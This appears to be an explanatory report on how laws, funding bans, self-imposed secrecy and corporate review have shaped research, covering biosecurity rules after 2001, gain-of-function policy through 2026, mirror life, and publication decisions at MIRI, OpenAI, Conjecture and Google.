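In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order plague bacteria from a laboratory supplier. No law stopped him from owning them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of "select agents", organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public health. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), anyone who shipped or received a select agent from April 1997 had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but laboratories that only kept one did not.

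In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete. Congress then passed two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, and barred some people, such as anyone convicted of a serious crime, from handling listed agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register any listed agents they held, put staff through a government security check and accept inspections. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities had registered, and 13,171 people had approval to work with the agents.

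These rules control access to organisms and do not require anyone to approve a paper, but they can still discourage scientists from studying a subject. At least two prominent scientists announced that they would stop working on listed agents rather than comply, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections instead of registering them. Morse, a CDC scientist who helped design the 1996 rules, warns that much of the evidence of harm is anecdotal and that some collections may already have been short of money.

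In surveys, researchers were more often irritated by the rules than opposed to them. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of researchers working on listed agents said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had to spend research money on security. In a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

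### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the main study of the rules' effects. It compares the published literature on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as a control.

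The number of anthrax and Ebola papers published each year rose markedly, even when the researchers excluded work the rules could not affect, such as review articles. But each million dollars of research funding produced fewer papers. The first two columns of figures below are the study's, as Morse reports them, and the last is calculated from them by division.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
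|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on listed agents. Part of that increase also occurred in research on *Klebsiella*, the control. If the costs of anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have risen by the same factor as the control's, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola.

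More new authors entered research on the two listed agents after 2002, with no such increase for *Klebsiella*. But turnover also rose, and many newcomers left. Morse suggests some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Others may have come for the grants and left because of the paperwork, but author lists do not show why people left.

Collaboration mostly grew. More organisations took part in research on both Ebola and anthrax, and the work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. Papers co-written by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, even though the controls on possession mattered least there. This decline could be a chilling effect on permitted work, but Dias and colleagues did not establish its cause. Grant's *Biosecurity laws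 hobble research* reports less foreign collaboration on both agents, a broader decline than Dias and colleagues found.

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that researchers had paid for guards, walls and security cameras, and that some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, waited about a month for access to its highest-security laboratory. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months of checks before they could begin training in a less restricted one. The Army had added its own rules, so the two laws did not cause all of this delay. Hensley told Grant that the regulations were "the price of doing business", and she continued to work on Ebola.

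### The rise in biodefence money

The rules arrived as federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in the 2001 fiscal year to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Anthrax research became better funded as well as more burdensome, so the growth in papers and authors shows only that the rules and the money together attracted more people than they drove away. Without the new money, the same rules might have driven most researchers out of the field.

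The funding boom also complicates the cost figures, because the government spent some of the money on a network of high-security laboratories, and construction produces no papers. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research being done, the rising price of laboratory animals or the salaries that universities increasingly charged to grants. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable boom, so using it as a comparison can't remove the boom's effect. The rules alone probably raised costs by less than the table suggests.

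Comparing countries might help separate the two influences. Germany passed no new biosecurity law in response to the events of 2001 and relied on its existing safety rules. France adopted highly restrictive regulations backed by judicial penalties, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*.

Biodefence money may have caused topic drift in the rest of microbiology too. In an open letter in 2005, microbiologists complained that it was drawing support away from other research. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH responsible for the field, replied that its spending outside biodefence had grown by more than 50% since 2000 (yearly budgets in NIAID 2005). The budgets don't show whether scientists had moved to anthrax because it was easier to fund.

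It is also unclear how much safer the rules made the country. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments. But the laboratories had not kept comparable records before registration, and many of the listed organisms occur in nature. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, so checks on outsiders would have done little to stop whoever sent them.

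### The two bird flu papers of 2011

The laws of 2001 and 2002 dealt with organisms, but some policymakers also began to worry about findings. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes this concern as a departure from earlier policy, which had focused on physically controlling pathogens.

The new concern became a public dispute in 2011. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

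In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. The most important fact, that the virus could acquire this ability, was already public. Flu researchers and health officials in affected countries had a legitimate use for the details, but nobody had a working system for deciding who should receive them. Anyone writing reporting standards for AI tests on biological risk has to settle a similar question.

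In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted until January 2013. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they wanted to give others time to discuss the work, and that new US rules followed in February.

The board changed its mind much sooner. After examining revised manuscripts in March 2012, it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and members had heard new evidence that the findings could help health officials monitor the virus. The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

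The dispute delayed both papers by several months and stopped related experiments for a year, but the two best-known teams did not abandon the subject. Less established researchers may have responded differently, but their responses are harder to trace because they had no papers in dispute and reporters did not cover them.

### The funding pause of 2014–2017

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Such experiments are called gain-of-function research because the pathogen gains a new ability. The government also asked researchers who already had funding for this work to pause voluntarily.

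When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The exemptions suggest that the original definition covered work that officials did not want to stop. It is less clear whether the researchers on the other 11 projects waited, redesigned their experiments, found private money or changed subject. Fouchier and Kawaoka stayed in the field, and by early 2019 government reviewers had approved new work by both.

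Berger (2018) assessed the rules on listed agents and other sensitive research, and included abandoned projects, lost training and lost laboratory capacity among their possible indirect effects. Measuring these effects would require following research teams for years after a restriction ended, as Gross did with the owners of secret patents.

### How NIH applied the 2025 order

The Biden administration issued more detailed rules in May 2024. They expanded the range of studies that needed special review but were narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the rules were clearer and deserved an A minus.

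President Trump ordered their replacement a year later. His executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, blamed the previous administration for insufficient oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research". It required agencies to pause or end funding for such work until a new policy was ready. It gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

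Within days, on 7 May, NIH announced that it would refuse new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 18 June it told institutions to check all their projects and, by 30 June, report any that met the definition (Elliott, 2025). They had 12 days to apply a definition that experts had already criticised as vague and likely to cover fairly safe studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

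Forty projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new US rules for high-risk pathogen research. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that did not directly involve a pathogen.

Scientists have complained that unclear definitions also discourage permitted work. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University alleged that the later policy was intended to chill all research on infectious disease. The suspensions are documented, but the evidence that laboratories have dropped permitted work is mainly warnings that they will.

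### The funding ban of July 2026

The new policy appeared on 28 July 2026, dated eight days earlier. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research on a biological agent that meets two conditions:

- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct pathogen.
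- It could have "significant negative societal consequences".

Research that might meet the definition can receive money only after an outside body has reviewed it and recommended funding. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A ban on privately funded experiments would need a new law.

The listed-agent rules let researchers check whether an organism is on a list, but the new policy requires them to predict what an experiment might do and confirm their judgement in writing before applying for funding. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned research can lose their current funding and their eligibility for future funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. There is no such penalty for mistakenly dropping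 a permitted study, so researchers who are uncertain have a strong reason to choose a safer subject.

The policy limits the guesswork somewhat. An experiment "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so a remote technical possibility does not count. Lipsitch was still unsure what this would mean in practice, and said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive".

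The policy gives less attention to publication than to funding. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work but does not require it. However, a researcher's plan for reducing risk may include warning a publisher before submitting a manuscript, and the funding agency can make the plan a condition of the grant.

The review body is due to be in place by 18 October 2026, and agencies are due to give institutions guidance by mid-November. The 2025 suspensions continue until both are in place. NIH (2026) has also proposed extending its biosafety rules to all biohazards and reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Comments are open until 19 October.

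### Lost preparedness and reduced risk

Opponents of the ban fear it will leave the country less able to deal with outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology supports strict oversight but warned that stopping research in such broadly defined categories would impede the response to future epidemics (ASM, 2026). Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) made a similar objection. To test whether a vaccine or drug will keep working, researchers may need to know how a pathogen could escape it, and some of that work resembles the banned research. The policy allows reviewers to weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its risks, so its effect on such work will depend largely on their judgment.

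Supporters of the U.S. ban on high-risk life sciences research expect it to leave fewer opportunities for a catastrophic accident. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the ban as a way to protect American lives. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed it and noted that it covers experiments like the H5N1 studies of Fouchier and Kawaoka. In his view, a laboratory that gives up such work removes a danger, and the absence of papers on it is the policy's intended result.

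This disagreement is hard to settle from past experience. The benefits of pathogen research are usually modest and hard to trace to one paper. The harm that critics fear is unlikely in any given year but could include millions of deaths, so a decade without an accident is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking. Clark and colleagues ask scientists to measure the harms of research before suppressing it, which is hard to do when a single event would account for nearly all of the harm.

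Both sides can agree that avoiding low-risk work is a loss. A tuberculosis researcher who abandons a safe study because the definition is unclear reduces preparedness without making anyone safer. Narrow definitions and quick answers from reviewers would reduce that loss, even with the ban on the most dangerous experiments in place.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Some biologists decided for themselves that research toward making mirror bacteria should stop. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. No one has made one, and the scientists who studied the question in 2024 thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away.

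That December, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and released a 299-page technical report. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules by their shape and often miss mirror versions. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, but if it were robust enough, it might survive outside the laboratory, infect many species and spread out of control. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had once seen making such organisms as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

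This is topic avoidance in the sense used throughout this report, but its authors defend it as the right choice. They published their reasons, so other scientists can challenge them. They also stopped before anyone had nearly finished a mirror organism or built a career that depended on one. Szilard, by contrast, had to ask for silence when several laboratories were already close to the same result and competing to publish it. The authors want research on individual mirror molecules to continue. The body does not easily break these molecules down, so they could become long-lasting drugs, and making them does not require a living mirror cell.

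The case against mirror life depends on inference from existing experiments, because no mirror organism exists to study. If the inference is wrong, abandoning the work also prevents the most direct test of it. The authors accept this because they think a failed test could do irreversible harm. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that nearly everyone agrees with their conclusion. There is less agreement on what to do. Some of the scientists want a ban or tight restrictions, as Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, but researchers disagree about whether a ban is appropriate at this stage.

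The hardest part is defining which work on mirror molecules needs review. A method for making larger mirror molecules could lead to a better drug and bring a mirror cell closer. The 2026 US policy covers the subject in a footnote that bans federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms" and does not mention the molecules. A chemist who wants to build more of a cell's machinery in mirror form must therefore judge how close to an organism the work can come before it needs review.

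## AI safety groups that chose not to publish

The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria gave up the work and published their reasons. Some AI safety groups have instead continued research that they thought might be dangerous and kept the results private, though no government or funder required the secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, made most of its new research private in 2018, partly because its staff held back from risky ideas when they expected to publish. Two years later it reported that its main project had largely failed.

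### How alignment research could speed up AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Someone who understands how to direct a powerful system may also learn how to build one, so a safety group that publishes could help less careful developers.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that he could not tell whether MIRI's results would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and that it might take five or ten years to find out. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster. Probability theory looks just as harmless, but researchers relied on it to discover machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much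 about it.

He conceded that the danger was smaller if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was already close, because developers would then reach it with existing methods before they could use MIRI's ideas. But his colleagues disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

### MIRI's decision of November 2018

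Under the new policy, MIRI kept results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. The policy covered most of its research, including a programme started in 2017. That programme sought a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI described this aim publicly but withheld the technical details.

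Soares also argued that secrecy helped MIRI's researchers think. They knew that an idea about alignment might also make AI more powerful, and many shied away from new ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. At retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. MIRI's secrecy policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety only before wider release.

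In most of the earlier cases, researchers avoided subjects because someone else might object. At MIRI, researchers acted as their own reviewers and avoided ideas because the results might be published. Soares thought these might include most of the ideas MIRI needed. If he was right, withholding results can reduce topic avoidance. But his evidence was the researchers' own impressions, and people may enjoy a closed retreat for other reasons, such as the absence of interruptions.

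He also thought that publishing took a lot of time and did little good. MIRI's ideas were still half-formed, and people who had read its papers often misunderstood their purpose. He could believe this and still fear misuse, because an idea that is useless today might become powerful in ten years. But over those ten years, other safety researchers might also have found a good use for it.

Soares expected not publishing to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, persuade donors that its work deserved support, and collaborate with the few outsiders who studied the same problems.

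### Secrecy inside the organisation

MIRI was keeping research secret before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that many colleagues were working on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. Managers told staff not to ask one another what they were working on, since an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put them in touch with anyone doing something similar. She also says that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, arguing that discussing the question would bring AGI closer.

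Her account is highly critical, and a former colleague disputes parts of it. If she remembers the rule correctly, it worked against the free exchange of ideas that Soares later gave as a reason for secrecy. She left a year before the announcement, so she can't show whether the rule was still in force then.

Because MIRI could not show applicants its newest work, it relied more on personal contact. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the private research, also interviewed engineers and taught computer scientists at workshops on AI risk. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he describes a grant programme that let people study machine learning for three months before moving into AI safety.

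Recruitment held up fairly well. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire around ten researchers in two years. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three hires so far and gave six to eight as the most likely total. By December 2019 the total was eight, with a ninth due in February (MIRI, 2019). The policy covered only about half of those two years, and the count doesn't show who chose not to apply.

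Donations also continued. The fundraiser that followed the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI 2018), well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. In 2020, roughly two-thirds of MIRI's income came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. A large funder can ask questions in private, but small donors have to rely on what they can read. One commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal made this point and asked for a list of its outputs and budgets, and at least the number of hours spent on projects too dangerous to describe.

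### The results and the later change of direction

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon, and that secrecy would speed it up considerably. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope for it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to different experiments. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told supporters that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

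MIRI's disappointing results cannot be attributed to secrecy alone. Soares named three possible causes: mistakes in carrying out the work, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy, though it could have contributed to the mistakes by depriving the staff of criticism. No similar project published everything, so the effect of secrecy cannot be judged by comparison. A small team trying to replace the foundations of machine learning was also likely to fail under any publication policy.

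It is equally hard to say whether secrecy kept anything useful from developers of more powerful AI. An approach that failed on its own terms probably had little to offer them, but outsiders can't check this or learn from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people are afraid to propose strange ideas because they imagine that MIRI has already tried something similar, failed and never written it up. If so, one group's secrecy would be leading others to avoid topics, but the author gives this as an impression and names no abandoned project.

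Secrecy mostly hid MIRI's topics rather than changing them. An early version of the private programme dates from about 2015, and the programme itself was under way a year before the announcement. MIRI also continued to publish on some older subjects. In 2020 this public work included Cartesian frames, a mathematical description of agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole, so its papers were a misleading guide to its interests. Within each subject, the closed retreats may have led staff to ideas they would otherwise have avoided, but only the staff could know whether this happened.

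MIRI made a larger change later, for a different reason. Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now argues openly for an international halt to developing superhuman AI, and Scher's 2026 catalogue of ways to support such a halt is part of that work.

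Abram Demski, who published several of MIRI's theoretical papers, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that some valuable work should still be secret. But his time at MIRI left him with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive research, because he found it hard to see how such work could have a positive impact.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but it withheld the full model and released only a small version. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI also wanted to start a discussion about when AI researchers should withhold their work. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, but many machine learning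 researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and said the decision made its results harder to check.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable values that a language model learns in training. OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave it time to study each version's risks before releasing the next.

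Four outside institutions studied the larger models in the meantime. In a Cornell experiment, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected some of the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Two other universities examined its biases and how to detect its output. Withholding the full model did not drive researchers away from the subject, and the partnerships brought some of them into it.

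OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had publicly released a full-size model by August. One replicator, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the August version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also acknowledges that the company could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay worked or that nobody noticed the misuse. By then other groups had released larger language models, and OpenAI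 said it was completing the staged release partly as a test case for developers of future models.

OpenAI has since become one of the largest AI companies, and disputes over its publication limits since 2024 have concerned its employees' research.

### Conjecture's rules

Leahy later led Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out detailed rules for handling hazardous information, defined as anything that could bring AGI sooner. Even Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training models faster could count as hazardous, because revealing it might draw attention to the technique. The rules don't cover information that would merely embarrass the company.

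The policy divides projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only certain groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Each secret or private project has a written list of who knows what. A coordinator, initially Leahy, has access to all of them and settles disputes. Staff, including senior managers, lose their jobs if they deliberately leak information. Employees should tell anyone who asks them directly that a secrecy policy exists and why.

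Conjecture justified the limits within the company with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has probability *p* of keeping every secret, the chance that nothing leaks is *p*³⁰, which is 74% for *p* = 99%, 21% for *p* = 95%, and 4% for *p* = 90%.

It was much easier to make a project secret than to publish it. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. To make private work public, every member of the project had to agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outside advisers. This rule protected against a hasty release, but it also meant one cautious member could block a harmless paper indefinitely. Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter. The 2022 text is still on its website, though that doesn't show whether staff still follow it.

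### Whether to publish interpretability research

By 2023 the argument had moved to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers hope to use it to detect problems such as a model deceiving its users. They could also use it to design better models.

H3, a design for language models that appeared in December 2022, was an early test case. For a text of length *n*, computation grows as *n*² in the standard design but only as *n* log *n* with H3's method, so long texts take much less computation to process. H3's designers credited Anthropic's interpretability research as an inspiration, according to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied there that, to his knowledge, no advance of this kind had contributed to the best models.

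The H3 paper prompted Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* in 2023. They recommended publishing most work widely but showing a few trusted people first any findings that might improve AI's capabilities. They warned against taking reassurance from the lack of harm so far, because a few major papers would probably cause most of the harm, and because interpretability may have been harmless only while it was not good enough to be useful.

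The researchers they consulted disagreed. Soares wanted a large community that shared results only among its members. Lucius Bushnaq, who expected a real understanding of neural networks to help both alignment and capabilities, wanted safety groups to agree on confidentiality rules before they needed them. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, thought the field needed many more people and opposed secrecy that would keep them out. He added that most research too harmful to publish was not worth doing, and Stephen Casper of MIT made a similar point. Nanda and Casper were in effect recommending topic avoidance, which Soares had adopted secrecy at MIRI partly to prevent.

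The effect of secrecy depends on how the field makes progress. If one great insight will solve the problem, a small closed group might find it. One contributor to the discussion argued that progress comes instead from thousands of small improvements to shared software, in which case secrecy does far more harm. That contributor would have accepted AI capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

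Open publication has largely prevailed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper among its contributors, along with staff of the rival companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A list of unsolved problems reveals less than a solution would, so Bushnaq could sign it and still favour keeping some results confidential. Companies also reserve the right to withhold work. *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public)* quotes Anthropic as saying that it considers no research area automatically safe to publish and reviews every release. Such decisions matter more as safety research moves from universities into AI companies, a shift that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

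*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of outside correction. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. If either group had kept its result private, nobody would have noticed the conflict.

Some researchers now want interpretability research to improve models. The Stanford blog post *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that studies of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, have already led to fundamental improvements. The post urges colleagues to look for more methods that lead from analysis to better models. Soares would see such success as a reason to stop publishing.

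Nanda said newcomers without a mentor were often very stressed about accidentally advancing AI capabilities, and he told them to worry less. Some may have chosen safer subjects or left the field, but no one in the 2023 discussion named anyone who had.

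## Paper review at Google and DeepMind since 2020

MIRI and Conjecture imposed secrecy on themselves, but Google's researchers need their employer's approval to publish. In June 2020 the company began an extra review of research on "sensitive topics", and its reviewers asked researchers working on at least three AI papers to avoid casting its technology in a negative light. DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, later introduced a six-month embargo on some papers. There is good evidence that review changed the wording of papers. Company research on AI safety has become concentrated in a few subjects, but nobody has shown that review caused this.

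### The sensitive-topics review

Google already checked its scientists' papers for problems such as disclosing trade secrets. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Business Recorder, 2020), a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and interviews, revealed an additional review, which three employees said had begun in June.

The new policy applied before a project started as well as before a paper appeared. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued topics such as face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that detects emotions or opinions), and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Its list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, Covid-19, religion, insurance, location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend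 content, and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal web page that even projects that seemed inoffensive increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

Reviewing a paper for reputational risk leaves much more room for editorial control than checking it for trade secrets, because the reviewer has to judge how a finding will look to the public and can't just point to a sentence that reveals a secret. Early consultation also meant a researcher could drop an idea after one discouraging meeting, though Reuters reported no project that ended this way.

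Google's researchers still published many papers. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said in December 2020 that they had published more than 200 on responsible AI development in the previous year. Reuters learned of the three altered papers from staff and internal correspondence, so there may have been others.

### The three altered papers

| Subject | In the draft | After review |
|---|---|---|
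| Systems that recommend content | "Concerns" that the systems can promote disinformation and unfair results, offer too little variety and lead to political polarisation; a mention of YouTube, which Google owns | A statement that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no references to Google products |
| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes made by Google Translate | A softer reference |
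| Extracting a language model's training data | An explanation of how leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | No discussion of these legal risks |

The first paper, *What are you optimizing for?*, changed the most. Shortly before its publication in summer 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. The published paper described a possible benefit where the draft had warned of harm. Both versions could be accurate, since a recommendation system can spread good or bad information. The published paper also gave no credit to Google's researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

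The evidence on the translation paper comes from one unnamed source. In the published text, the authors write in one sentence that they used Google Translate and in another that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations". A careful reader could infer that the inaccurate translations came from Google Translate.

All three teams kept their subjects. The changes resemble relabelling, except that company reviewers, rather than the researchers, wanted the milder words.

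### Carlini's email

The training-data paper is the best documented of the three because one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, described the edits in writing. Carlini and his co-authors found that a language model could reproduce parts of the internet text it was trained on, including personal data and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Getting the paper approved took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers.

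On 8 February 2021 Carlini sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words, in which he called edits by company lawyers "deeply insidious". Reuters obtained the email and described it in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, published by ARY News. The lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The authors also had to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content.

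Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the topic, but that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately, so it had edited the text thoroughly. This is a plausible reason for removing "breach" and "sensitive", which have particular meanings in privacy law. It doesn't explain the change from "concerns" to "considerations", since neither is a legal term. It also doesn't explain the deletion of a finding, unless the lawyers thought the finding was wrong.

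The paper described a way to extract private text from a model, which could help an attacker. But the edits on Carlini's list reduced Google's legal and reputational risk and would have done little to stop someone from copying the method. They are therefore a poor precedent for withholding research on dangerous capabilities to protect the public.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

By the time Carlini sent his email, Google was already in a public dispute with its ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team of 12 that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The title refers to a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. *Stochastic Parrots* warned that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudices from their training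 text, which disadvantages marginalised groups.

Late in 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She objected, and her employment ended within days. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned the order. Google said she had set conditions for staying, and that it had accepted her resignation and moved up its date. Dean said the paper had reached reviewers too late and dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

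Gebru and Google disagree about how her job ended, but both say Google objected to publishing the paper. Google could not stop the outside authors from publishing it, and it appeared in March 2021.

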